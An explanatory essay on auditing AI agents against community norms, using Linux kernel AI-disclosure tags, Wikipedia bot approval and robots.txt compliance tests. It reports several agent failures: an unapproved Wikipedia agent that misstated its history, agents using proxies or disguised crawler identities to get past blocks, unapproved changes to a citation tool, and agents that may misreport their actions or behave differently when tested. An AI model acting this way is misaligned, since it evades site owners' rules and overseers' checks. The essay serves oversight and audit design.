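# Independent auditors and red teams for checking that AI agents follow community norms

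## What it means to audit an AI agent against a community's norms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems with little supervision. While a chatbot returns text, an agent told to fix a bug can open a project's files, edit them, run the tests and prepare the change for submission. Estimates cited by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, put adoption of such coding agents on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, at close to 30% overall in early 2026 and at 76% among new projects. Other agents edit encyclopaedias, browse websites and run business processes. Many of the places where agents work have their own rules. An audit, which checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a signed opinion, is one way to find out whether an agent follows them.

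"Community norm" has no settled technical meaning. Here it means a written or customary rule of conduct kept by the group in whose space an agent acts. The same piece of work can also fall under other kinds of rules. Suppose an engineer has an agent write a patch (a proposed change to code) for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Copyright law limits what the agent may copy, and a court can enforce it. The company behind the model may have a usage policy against malware, which it enforces by closing accounts. The engineer's employment contract may bar her from showing the agent confidential code, and that contract binds only her and her employer. For most of 2026, the kernel's developers also asked that patches made with AI help carry a label. Only this labeling request is a community norm, and the usual penalty for ignoring such a norm is that a maintainer, the person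 who decides which changes enter a part of the project, ignores the patch.

These categories overlap a little, because a community custom can have legal weight. For example, kernel rules also forbid agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line to a patch, because only a human can legally certify that the contributor has the right to submit the code.

### From the text of a rule to a verdict

The labelling rule is a convenient example because disclosure rules are common and the kernel's developers argued about theirs in public. Hora and colleagues classified 281 AI policies, most of them from popular open-source projects, and found that 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use, while 4.6% explicitly do not require it. In September 2026, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page stated that contributions "should include an Assisted-by tag" in the form "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language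 model). Contributors could add the names of specialised analysis tools but were not supposed to list basic tools such as compilers and editors.

An auditor cannot test that sentence as it stands and has to turn it into a criterion, a norm restated so that a tester can decide from evidence whether it was kept. One possible criterion is that every patch containing code that an LLM wrote carries the line "Assisted-by: LLM" when the submitter sends it to the mailing list. This wording settles questions that the original left open. "Containing code" exempts a contributor who used an LLM only to translate the note accompanying the change. Kernel developers did not agree on such cases; one suggestion, which Christian Brauner (2026) quoted on the mailing list, was that contributors state how much they had used an LLM, from a translated note up to "everything". "When the submitter sends it" matters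 because the tag may be removed later. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, reported in July that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags out before applying patches (Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*). An auditor who looked only at the finished kernel would blame agents for omissions that a human had made.

The auditor then needs evidence of two facts about each patch: whether it has the tag, and whether an LLM wrote the code. Anyone can look up the tag, but the patch itself is weak evidence of whether an LLM wrote it. Vlastimil Babka, a kernel developer quoted in a reply by Jori Koolstra (2026), pointed out that contributors can deny using an LLM, and that even when a submission has many signs of LLM authorship "there is no definite proof".

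This is why project-wide totals are of little use in an audit. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports, from a count by the news site LWN, that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 development cycle, about 10%, carried the tag. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because the first is a count of changes and the second is a guess about people, but the gap between use and disclosure is probably not small. Even an exact rate for the whole project would not show whether a particular agent had complied.

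A test has to establish which patches the agent helped write. A March 2026 message by Corbet quotes a proposal to make the kernel's patch-checking script validate an Assisted-by tag when it finds one. Such a script would catch a misspelt tag but let through a patch with no tag. A tester could instead give the agent a hundred bugs in a private copy of the kernel, watch it write the fixes, and count how many it labels. Or the tester could match the operator's logs for the past quarter with the patches the operator's staff sent. Both methods need a verifier, the person, program or model that decides whether a recorded action broke the norm. A few lines of code can check for a tag. Many projects also require contributors to understand the code they submit, and checking that probably takes a person asking questions.

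If all hundred fixes carry the tag, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, assuming the trials are independent of one another and resemble real work. If only 97 carry it, whether the agent passes depends on a threshold that the community never set. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes two approaches. Auditors who could be liable for false assurance have reason to stay close to a yes-or-no question, but where no agreed standard exists, the audit may involve weighing several factors. In both cases, according to NTIA, auditors must disclose their scope and method, because readers cannot otherwise understand or compare the results.

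### Where judgement enters

Most of the difficulty is in how the norms are worded. The kernel page used "MUST NOT" to ban agents' sign-offs but only "should" for the tag, and an auditor has to decide whether "should" is a duty. The policy of Electron, a framework for building desktop applications, is softer still. Its maintainers "encourage" disclosure and add that the practice "is not used to police tool usage". *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), the earlier and smaller study by Hora's group, nonetheless lists this sentence as an example of required disclosure. Another careful reader could have classified it as optional. When two of the researchers separately classified a sample of 30 policies for the later study, they agreed on 162 of 180 judgements. That is respectable, but even with a shared scheme they differed on one judgement in ten when reading the policies, before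 anyone had tested an agent.

Exceptions to a rule can also be ambiguous. The kernel's rule exempted editors, but many code editors now have a built-in language model that completes lines as the programmer types, and the text leaves unclear whether a completed line is the work of an editor or of an LLM. The term "AI" is also hard to define. In reporting on a proposed resolution to label AI-generated contributions, LWN compared pinning down the terminology to nailing jelly to a tree.

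It may also be unclear who has the authority to make the rule. Corbet was nervous about applying even a small change to the tag's format because he did not think it was his role to set such policy, and he asked whether the technical board that had produced the document agreed. Brauner wanted to drop the kernel-wide rule and let each subsystem require what it needed. On 8 October 2026, an invitation-only summit of about 30 kernel developers agreed to abandon the tag, and by early November the Linux kernel's official page no longer had a section on attribution. However, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reported that a separate kernel document on generated content would stay unchanged. A reply on the mailing list in July had already pointed out that this document "still clearly requests contributors to disclose" their use of code-generation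 tools. So a patch without the tag broke a rule in September but not in November, though undisclosed use may have remained a breach throughout. An audit opinion is therefore close to meaningless unless it gives the date and version of the norm.

An auditor also can't apply the same criterion to every community. According to a post on the Fedora project's forum, *Bad example?*, the Kubernetes project forbids Assisted-by lines in commit messages (the notes stored with each change) and wants the information in the pull request, the page where a contributor proposes the change. An agent that always adds the line to its commit messages would follow the kernel's rule but break the Kubernetes rule.

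Kernel developers also disagreed about whether a rule that nobody can enforce is worth having. Corbet told the summit that the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it. Babka objected that such a rule penalises people who disclose, so they will stop disclosing. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, answered that people learn from a policy what the project wants, which has value even if some of them cheat. All three argued as maintainers, who see only the patch. An auditor with the operator's logs could check the same rule in an afternoon. But operators would have to share their logs, and the ones hiding their AI use are the least likely to do so.

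### Audits and their neighbours

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as whether an agent can write a working kernel fix, but not whether the agent will add the disclosure tag. Red teaming comes closer to testing that. NTIA describes it as outside researchers using adversarial tactics to stress-test a system, though companies also run red teams of their own staff. A red team working on the disclosure rule might tell the agent that maintainers reject AI code without reviewing it and that its user would rather not mention AI. If the agent then leaves the tag out, the team has proved that the failure can happen but hasn't measured how often it happens to ordinary users. A red team that finds nothing may just have run out of time or ideas.

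An audit may use both kinds of test, but it ends in a signed opinion on whether the criteria were met. It therefore needs two sets of criteria, as NTIA notes, one for the thing audited and one for the auditor. Certification is an auditor's statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is another body's statement that the auditor is competent and impartial enough to certify. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents, relies on this arrangement. Usage varies, and what NTIA calls "auditor certification" serves much the same purpose as accreditation.

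### The parties

Five roles recur, and one party can hold several of them. The community owns the norm. The auditee is the developer or operator whose agent is being checked. The auditor does the checking, someone pays for it, and someone relies on the result, such as a maintainer deciding whether to read a patch, a firm buying the agent, or a regulator. Open-source maintainers own their norm and would rely on the audit, but they are often volunteers with no budget for one, so the auditee is more likely to pay.

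That is a threat to independence, meaning the auditor's freedom from control, payment or shared weaknesses that would bias its findings in the auditee's favour. (An auditor and auditee share a weakness if, for example, the same model writes the patches and judges them.) Formal rules help up to a point. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, and one of its tests is what other services the auditor provided to the company in the preceding 12 months. Some commenters to NTIA warned that an auditor can meet the formal rules and still not be independent, because the party that pays can capture it. An auditor can also have ties to companies that don't pay it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and takes no fees from AI companies, disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its subsidised use of the companies' products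 give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026.

### What the auditor may see

Access is what the auditor may see and do. It ranges from what anyone can find to what is available only inside the company, and each level lets the auditor answer a different question about a norm such as the disclosure rule.

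| Access | What an auditor could learn about the disclosure rule |
|---|---|
| Public traces: patches, edits, messages | Whether a tag is there, but seldom who wrote the code |
| Use of the agent, as a customer has it | How the agent behaves on tasks that the tester sets |
| Logs of real work: instructions, tool calls, results | Whether the agent left tags off patches for real users |
| The agent's code, settings and standing instructions | Whether the operator told it to leave the tag out |
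| Training data and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Whether training rewarded concealment, if the auditor knows how to look |
| Staff and internal documents | What the company knew of earlier failures and did about them |

The deepest level of access is not always the most useful. To find a missing tag, for example, an auditor would learn more from a month of logs than from the model's weights. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff, may have most of these levels of access at once.

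Access also depends on how much time auditors get. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the company's Astra model before its release but got four. SecureBio disclosed this under a voluntary standard that puts the time often needed at 20 or more. Auditors who have signed a nondisclosure agreement may see a great deal but be able to tell the public very little of it.

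### Why agents are harder to audit than chatbots

An auditor can usually judge a chatbot by reading its reply, but some norms for agents concern conduct that leaves no trace in the finished work. For example, the kernel's instructions for AI-assisted bug fixing require the assistant to read all of the process documentation before it starts and not to rely on parts found by keyword search. Only the record of the agent's steps can show whether it did this, even if the patch is perfect. Breaches also become more likely as tasks get longer. If the steps are independent, an agent that follows a rule 99% of the time at each step will complete fifty steps without a breach only about 60% of the time, so a test made of short tasks overstates how reliably it follows the rule on long ones.

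An agent with tools can break a norm in someone else's system, outside the conversation. It may report that it only drafted a message when it actually sent one, so the auditor needs the mail server's record as well as the agent's account. If the agent has memory, its behaviour today can depend on what a user told it weeks ago, which a tester starting from a fresh copy never sees. The agent and the norms also change over time, as the developer updates the model, the operator rewrites its instructions, and the community revises its rules. Of 92 dedicated AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, nearly all created in 2026, 51% had already been revised at least once.

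Auditing is harder when several agents work together. If one agent writes the code and another submits it, either might be responsible for adding the tag, and testing each alone could miss the failure. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results gain more sources of variance as the scope widens from a model to a system to several agents.

A tester who sends a hundred trial patches to the real kernel mailing list wastes the time of volunteers who never agreed to take part, and may well break the norms being tested. Using a private copy of the list avoids that harm but is less realistic, and the agent may notice that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make its behaviour in the test unrepresentative. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models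 in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. If he is right, logs of agents' real work will matter more than any staged test, but those logs are the hardest evidence for an outsider to get.

### Four questions for any audit

Who chooses the auditor, and who pays it? A company that picks its own auditor can also decline to hire that auditor again.

What can the auditor see? The answer should cover time and the right to publish as well as systems and files.

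Often nobody vouches for the auditor. Licences and accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but NTIA also warned that strict entry requirements could shrink an already small supply of evaluators, and said that openness about method may be the more important check. Two recent proposals would go further by grading how much an audit can be trusted.

If an agent labels a hundred patches in a private copy of the kernel, this shows only that it labelled them in that test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure such results are informative outside the test settings.

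## Wikipedia's approval process for bots

The English Wikipedia tests a bot by letting it make a limited number of real edits in public before deciding whether it may make more. On Wikipedia, a bot is a program that edits pages without a person deciding on each change. The community wrote its bot rules with simple scripts in mind, and in 2026 it had to apply them to agents built on language models.

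The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy sets a high standard for bots because they can edit much faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can do severe damage. An operator must show that the bot is harmless and useful, follows the site's other rules, doesn't waste resources, and performs only tasks "for which there is consensus". The bot needs its own account, with a name that makes clear it is automated. Its user page must identify the operator's account, and the operator must repair any damage the bot causes.

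Some of these rules are already close to being criteria. For example, anyone can check the log to see whether a bot stayed under twenty edits a minute, the accepted limit without explicit approval. But the log doesn't show whether a bot is harmless, so the process has people judge that from a trial.

### From request to decision

Wikipedia's bot policy gives the example of a bot that archives old discussions for a WikiProject, a group of editors who work on one subject. The steps below are an illustration based on that example. The operator, who should be an editor in good standing with experience of this kind of work, files a request on a public page. The request states exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast it will run, and whether a person assists it. It also links to a discussion where the project's members agreed that they wanted the bot. Anyone may comment or ask questions.

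A member of the Bot Approvals Group, the volunteers who decide on requests, then usually approves a short trial and sets its terms. During the trial, the bot archives real discussions on the live page, slowly enough for people to check its edits, while the operator reviews them and fixes mistakes. If the bot archives a thread that people are still using, the operator corrects the code and the group extends the trial. If the second run goes well and the task has support, the group approves it, and a bureaucrat, an editor with the power to assign user rights, gives the account a "bot" flag. The request goes into a public archive.

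The approval covers only the named task. The operator could change how old a thread must be before the bot archives it, but should file a new request before archiving another project's page. The group may approve that request quickly. It can also skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks, especially when it trusts the operator.

The policy sets no fixed length for trials. If a bot makes 50 trial edits without an error, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%, by the same calculation as for the hundred kernel patches. At twenty edits a minute, that would mean about 70 bad edits an hour. This is probably too pessimistic for an archiving script, because the same code treats similar pages the same way. A language-model agent may handle two nearly identical pages differently, so a clean trial is weaker evidence of what it will do next.

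Approval also makes a bot less visible, since the flag hides its edits by default from the site's list of recent changes. Later checking therefore depends a good deal on editors happening to notice mistakes. They can complain to the operator or use the stop button that many bots have. Any administrator, an experienced editor with extra powers, may block a bot that runs without approval or goes outside its approved task. An editor who thinks the approval itself was wrong can ask on a public noticeboard for it to be re-examined, and the bot may then face new conditions or lose its approval. Refused applicants can appeal there too.

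### Who the checkers are

Members of Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group have experience writing and running bots. Editors nominate themselves or others on the group's talk page, and the nomination must also appear on four other discussion pages. After seven days an uninvolved bureaucrat closes the discussion. A member with no bot-related activity for two years loses the position after a week's notice.

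The members are unpaid because reviewing bots is part of the volunteer work by which editors run the site, and the policy sets no fee for a request. Reviewers therefore don't depend on applicants for future contracts, and an applicant cannot shop around for a lenient firm. The community itself judges reviewers' competence when it discusses their nominations, whereas commercial accreditation of the kind AIUC-1 uses relies on an outside body.

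The group's members run bots themselves, so they may share ideas about how many mistakes are tolerable with the operators they check. Open comment can partly remedy this if people take part. According to the policy, the wider community has often objected after learning that a few editors had agreed to something on a quiet talk page, so applicants should notify the parts of the site that their bot will affect.

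### What the public record leaves out

Wikipedia's edit log records which account changed a page, when, and what text it added or removed. Using the log and the archived approval request, an outsider can recheck the Bot Approvals Group's decision years later without the bot operator's help. Few auditors in this field can offer records that allow this kind of independent check.

The record shows much less about the software behind the account. The policy encourages operators to publish their source code but doesn't require it. However, the operator of a bot with administrator powers must show any unpublished code to a group member or administrator who asks. The 2024 text doesn't require operators to name a language model or disclose its instructions. An operator could therefore replace the model after the trial, and the log would show only any resulting change in the edits. The log also doesn't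 record which pages a bot reads. A bot that downloads millions of pages may break the policy's rule against bulk downloading, but only someone with the server's traffic records would see it.

### When bots undo each other

Someone with a complete log of edits can still draw the wrong conclusion by counting the wrong thing, as an older dispute about bots shows. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) studied reverts, which are edits that undo someone's work by restoring a page to an earlier state. It covered the first ten years of 13 language editions, 2001 to 2010, and identified which bots had reverted which others. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. The figure for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. The paper interpreted this as conflict, with well-meant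 bots undoing each other's edits for years because nobody coordinated them.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts reverts per editor, and a bot makes many more edits than a person. At the policy's normal speed limit, a bot can make 105 edits in a little over five minutes.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the study with later data. They looked at the time between edits, read individual cases in light of how bot operators work, and used a program to sort the reverts by purpose, based on the notes attached to edits. They found that the overwhelming majority were routine work, much of it cooperative.

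Bots can appear to be in conflict when both are working as intended. For example, if editors rename an article, a bot updates its redirects, the pages that forward readers to it. If they change the name back, another bot updates the redirects again, which restores the earlier text and so counts as a revert. Bots also appeared to conflict over links between language editions. Bots had added these links to articles for years, and when the links moved to Wikidata, a shared database, in 2013, other bots removed them in bulk. The bot policy now allows such removals where Wikidata already has the link.

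I find no reason to doubt the original counts, but the later study makes it hard to interpret them as conflict. An auditor counting an agent's breaches can make the same mistake, because the log shows only that one edit undid another. Someone who knows the community's practices has to decide whether that was a violation.

### Agents that never applied

Wikipedia's early measures against language models dealt with text that people had pasted in. In August 2025, editors adopted a rule that let administrators quickly delete AI-generated articles that met certain criteria. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quoted the argument for the rule, which was that deleting bogus content had to be as quick as generating it. The rules on accounts were less clear. In October, a commenter in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's newspaper, asked for a link to the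 policy that justified blocking editors for "large language model usage".

The first test with a declared agent came in March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an account of that name began editing in the first week of the month and created several articles. On 6 March, volunteers who review new pages flagged the writing as AI-generated. The account replied that it was an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's language model. One editor stopped the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and another blocked the account. The Signpost (2026) described this as the first block of an account run by a self-proclaimed AI agent.

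The agent had no bot approval. It admitted this in a blog post that Gizmodo quoted, writing "I hadn't filed for approval". It also claimed that it had been editing "for weeks", which doesn't fit The Wikipedian's dates. The account's public list of edits can settle such questions, and is better evidence than an agent's own statements.

Some editors argued that the existing rule on "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that an agent could edit as slowly as a person. I think speed matters less under the policy's wording than this exchange suggests. According to Gizmodo's account of the blog, the agent chose its articles and made changes without human approval. That fits the policy's definition of a bot at any speed, and editing slowly would mainly make the agent harder to notice.

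Filing a request probably wouldn't have helped it much. Under the policy, unsupervised bots shouldn't make changes that normally need human attention, such as correcting spelling. An operator can get an exception by demonstrating that there will be no false positives or by winning community consensus for running the bot unsupervised. Writing whole articles is a much harder case than correcting spelling, and a guideline already in force barred using language models to generate new articles from scratch.

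After the block, editors could verify little about the operator. When the blocking editor asked about the account's purpose, the agent gave a long answer that named its alleged operator. Editors could not tell whether the name was right, and Wikipedia has strict rules against exposing people's identities. (The bot policy tells operators not to answer messages about a bot from the bot's account.) Someone tried the stop string again, and it failed. The agent then posted a complaint about the editors' conduct and lost access to its talk page. One editor found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts, which could be checked only because the code was public on GitHub.

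On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It made edits that appeared to come from a language model, ignored warnings, and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from ordinary homes. It stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it.

That month the community also tightened the rule on text with a new guideline that prohibits AI-generated content in articles, except for copy-editing one's own writing and help with translating articles from other language editions (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*). Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, said that it addressed problems with agents as well as people. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Reporters' Lab (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).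 By August, editors had extended speedy deletion to "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added technical signs for recognising them (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026, *Again and Again*). How the rule applies to code and templates remained unclear.

These decisions shifted much of the checking from the operator to the submitted text. An administrator can delete a page under the August rule without finding out whether a person or an agent submitted it.

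In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, disclosed edits that it believed came from OpenAI's agents. According to the Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), nobody had sought approval for them. Almost all were test edits in sandboxes, which are pages set aside for experiments. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool, apparently to make it fetch data from other sites. The English Wikipedia's policy allows a very small number of automated test edits in a sandbox without approval, so some of the sandbox edits might have been permissible there, and counting every unapproved edit as a violation could mislead. The exemption wouldn't cover the changes to the citation tool.

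The Foundation also traced millions of automated requests to agents it believed OpenAI operated, and said the traffic might have contributed to a partial outage in May. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reported that OpenAI was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia but had not independently verified a link to the outage. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, links to a published list of the suspect edits. Outsiders can inspect the edits, but the edits alone don't prove who ran the agents.

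### Whether volunteers can keep up

The Bot Approvals Group can probably keep up with operators who apply, because it reviews a task once and the bot may then make thousands of edits under that approval. But the process starts only when someone files a request. Undeclared agents are left to administrators and the volunteers who patrol new pages, who have to work from individual edits. The English Wikipedia has a little over 800 administrators, compared with about 1,000 in 2006, and The Signpost (2026) reported a new drop in active administrators in April.

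The two agents caught in March are weak evidence either way. Reviewers flagged TomWikiAssist quickly, within a week of its first edits, but its prose had recognisable signs of AI writing. One editor bet that anyone in the discussion could build an agent that would edit undetected. Nobody knows how many people have done so, and the number can't be found from the log, where a careful agent that doesn't declare itself looks like any other editor.

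Faster deletion helps once a reviewer has spotted an obvious case. Someone still has to check a doubtful page's sources and argue about it, which can easily take longer than the agent took to write the page.

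## Testing whether web agents obey robots.txt

Few websites have anything like Wikipedia's approval process. Most post their rules for automated visitors in a plain text file called robots.txt and rely on the visitors to read it. Anyone who runs a website can test whether an agent obeys the file, without the help or knowledge of the company behind the agent.

### What the file says

The webmaster Martijn Koster came up with robots.txt in 1994, after crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) had overwhelmed his site. According to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, it remained an informal standard until 2022, when it became a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that sets technical standards for the internet. A file might read:

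```
User-agent: PerplexityBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
```

The first pair of lines disallows the whole site for PerplexityBot. The second pair disallows the archive for every crawler that the file doesn't name. *RFC 9309*, the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, says that crawlers should not rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours. This is close to a criterion, since an auditor can check whether an agent requested a forbidden page more than a day after the ban appeared.

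Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. The standard says crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The file doesn't stop a server from sending a forbidden page to anyone who requests it. A site owner who wants to keep crawlers out needs a password or a firewall, and a firewall rule against one company's bots works only if the site can recognise them.

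A site has two main clues to who is visiting, the user-agent string and the IP address. The user-agent string, normally sent with every request, names the visiting software, but any program can send any name. The IP address shows which company's network the request came from. Many operators publish the addresses their bots use, so a visitor calling itself Googlebot from an unrelated network is suspicious. Addresses are harder to fake than names, though an operator can rent new ones.

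### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, published a test of Perplexity, a service that answers questions by reading web pages. Corral, Singhal and colleagues wrote in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that the test began after customers complained that Perplexity still had access to their content. These customers had banned Perplexity in robots.txt and set firewall rules against its two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, and they could see the firewall blocking both.

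Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and no public links led to. It added a robots.txt file banning all crawlers from every page, along with firewall rules blocking Perplexity's declared bots. Its staff then asked Perplexity questions about the domains, and the answers included details of the pages' content. Because the domains were new, the details were unlikely to have come from an old copy or another website, and Perplexity couldn't have been relying on an older robots.txt file.

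When the firewall blocked Perplexity's declared bot, Cloudflare saw requests from software posing as Chrome on a Mac. They came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and the addresses and networks kept changing. Cloudflare said it identified this crawler using machine learning and network signals, and had seen it on tens of thousands of domains. It counted 3–6 million disguised requests a day, compared with 20–25 million under Perplexity's own name. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised requests too, Perplexity's answers became less specific and drew on other sources.

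Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's declared bot, ChatGPT-User, fetched the robots.txt file and stopped. Cloudflare then removed the robots.txt ban but showed the bot a block page, and it stopped again. No other visitor came in its place.

Cloudflare sells bot management and said in its post that customers with a blocking rule were already protected, so it had a commercial reason to find evasion. An auditor paid by the company it audits has the opposite conflict of interest. Cloudflare also enforced its own finding by removing Perplexity from its list of verified bots and adding the disguised crawler to a rule that all its customers, including those on free plans, could use to block AI crawlers.

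### Whether Perplexity made the requests

Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch" and said its screenshots "show that no content was accessed", according to Dataconomy's *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of evading anti bot rules* (2025). In a longer reply, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity said Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it 3–6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also said that Cloudflare's diagram of Perplexity's crawling looked nothing like the real system, and that Cloudflare had obscured its method and declined to answer questions. Perplexity concluded that Cloudflare either wanted publicity or had made a basic error in traffic analysis.

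If Perplexity's figure is right, the company was responsible for at most about 1.5% of the disguised traffic. The post names the kinds of signals Cloudflare used but doesn't give enough detail for an outsider to repeat the identification, so readers can't tell whose estimate is closer.

The test on the new domains doesn't depend on that estimate. Even 45,000 requests a day is far more than the few the test needed, and a page that BrowserBase fetches on Perplexity's instructions still reaches Perplexity. The longer reply doesn't explain how details from those pages got into the answers. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that Perplexity obtained banned pages, but much weaker evidence that it did so millions of times a day.

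A tester could attribute visits more firmly by showing each visitor a page with a different random word. If the word shown to a supposed Chrome user then appeared in Perplexity's answer, that visit must have supplied the text, whoever owned the address. Outsiders would still have to trust the tester's logs, which a site's owner can edit undetected unless they are tamper-evident.

### What one university's server logs show

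Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, measured many bots at once and had no bot-blocking product to sell. The Duke University team collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites between 12 February and 29 March 2025. On one busy site, they also experimented by replacing the robots.txt file every two weeks. The original file banned almost nothing. The second version set a 30-second delay between requests, using a common instruction that isn't part of the official standard. The third confined most bots to one section of the site, and the fourth banned most bots from every page. At the university's request, the team exempted eight bots, most of them from search engines, from the last two versions.

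The scores run from 0 to 1. For the delay, a bot's score is the share of its waits that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the one-section rule, it is the share of requests that went to permitted pages. Under the full ban the only permitted request is for robots.txt itself, so a bot that reads the file and leaves scores 1. These are the averages for six of the study's nine types, weighted by number of requests:

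| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| AI data scrapers | 0.560 | 0.352 | 0.771 |
| AI search crawlers | 0.895 | 0.673 | 0.348 |
| Crawlers for search-marketing tools | 0.645 | 0.832 | 0.639 |
| Search engine crawlers | 0.777 | 0.365 | 0.186 |
| Headless browsers (browsers run without a window) | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |

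Across all types of bot, the average score fell from 0.618 for the delay to 0.261 for the full ban, and Kim and colleagues concluded that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. That may be true, but the two averages are not closely comparable, because many bots already waited 30 seconds before anyone asked them to, whereas almost any bot has to change its behaviour to score well under a full ban.

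The averages by type also need careful reading. The figures for AI assistants are identical to those for ChatGPT-User, so that row probably describes a single bot. The full-ban score for search engine crawlers is lower than the score of any of the five search engines the study lists individually, so other bots must be lowering the average, possibly including some that were exempt.

The comparison of each bot with its own behaviour under the original file is more informative. PerplexityBot scored 0.933 on the delay, but this was no significant change from its usual habits. It did shift towards the permitted section when the file confined it there. Under the full ban it scored 0.202, again with no significant change. ChatGPT-User changed sharply under the full ban and scored a perfect 1, but the one-section rule had no detectable effect on it. Cloudflare used a full ban, so its test would have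 missed this failure. (OpenAI may also have changed the bot between the spring and August.)

A weak score doesn't prove that the named company broke the rule, because another program may have used its bot's name. The researchers looked for bots that sent over 90% of their traffic from one network and treated visits from other networks as suspect. They flagged 18 bots, but most had only a few suspect visits. Googlebot, for example, had 33 out of 9,103. Impostors could explain only some of the breaches, although the university's filters may have kept other impostors out of the data.

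A bigger limitation is that the scores cover only bots that give a recognisable name. If Perplexity fetched a page while posing as Chrome, the visit wouldn't count against PerplexityBot. Cloudflare's design can detect such disguises because the tester knows which service received the question, but it covers only one service at a time and only pages that the tester has set up.

### Whether the rule covers an agent acting for a person

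Perplexity did not accept that all the requests Cloudflare attributed to it were its own, and it also denied that its agent's requests broke the norm. It argued that a crawler visits millions of pages to build a database whether or not anyone has asked for them, while its agent fetches a page because a person has asked a question. Perplexity said the agent uses the text immediately and doesn't store it or train on it. It added that Google also has "user-triggered fetchers" that put the user's request ahead of robots.txt. It warned that treating such tools as malicious bots would mean treating browsers and email clients the same way, and would make people's access to the web depend on whether infrastructure companies approved of their software.

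Cloudflare's staff prompted Perplexity with questions about the test domains, so the visits were probably the kind that Perplexity says isn't crawling. They all breached robots.txt under Cloudflare's interpretation of the norm, but not under Perplexity's.

The wording of the standard leaves unclear whether robots.txt applies to an agent fetching a single page for a user. It defines crawlers as "automated clients", which would include such an agent, but its example is a search engine following links to build an index. The standard's original purpose doesn't answer the question either. Fetching one page for one reader puts about as much load on a server as a human visit, but these fetches add up. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data in which crawling triggered by users grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

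Perplexity's comparison with a browser is weaker if a service keeps the pages it fetches. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search agents, states that they reuse a processed page across accounts, and that neither the user nor the publisher can see how the agent changed it. This finding is about AI search agents in general and doesn't show that Perplexity's claim about its own agent was false.

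Site owners can make their wishes clearer by naming the bots that fetch pages for users. Akamai's *AI Pulse Circadian Rhythms Reveal AI Bot Behavior* lists ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User separately from the bots that gather training data. The customers who complained to Cloudflare had blocked Perplexity-User by name, so there was little doubt about what they wanted. People still disagree about whether a site's owner may refuse software that a reader has chosen.

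An auditor should probably test whether an agent identifies itself honestly separately from whether it obeys robots.txt. Someone could accept Perplexity's whole argument about user requests and still object to an agent that is blocked under its own name and then returns identifying itself as Chrome.

### Signed requests and new preferences

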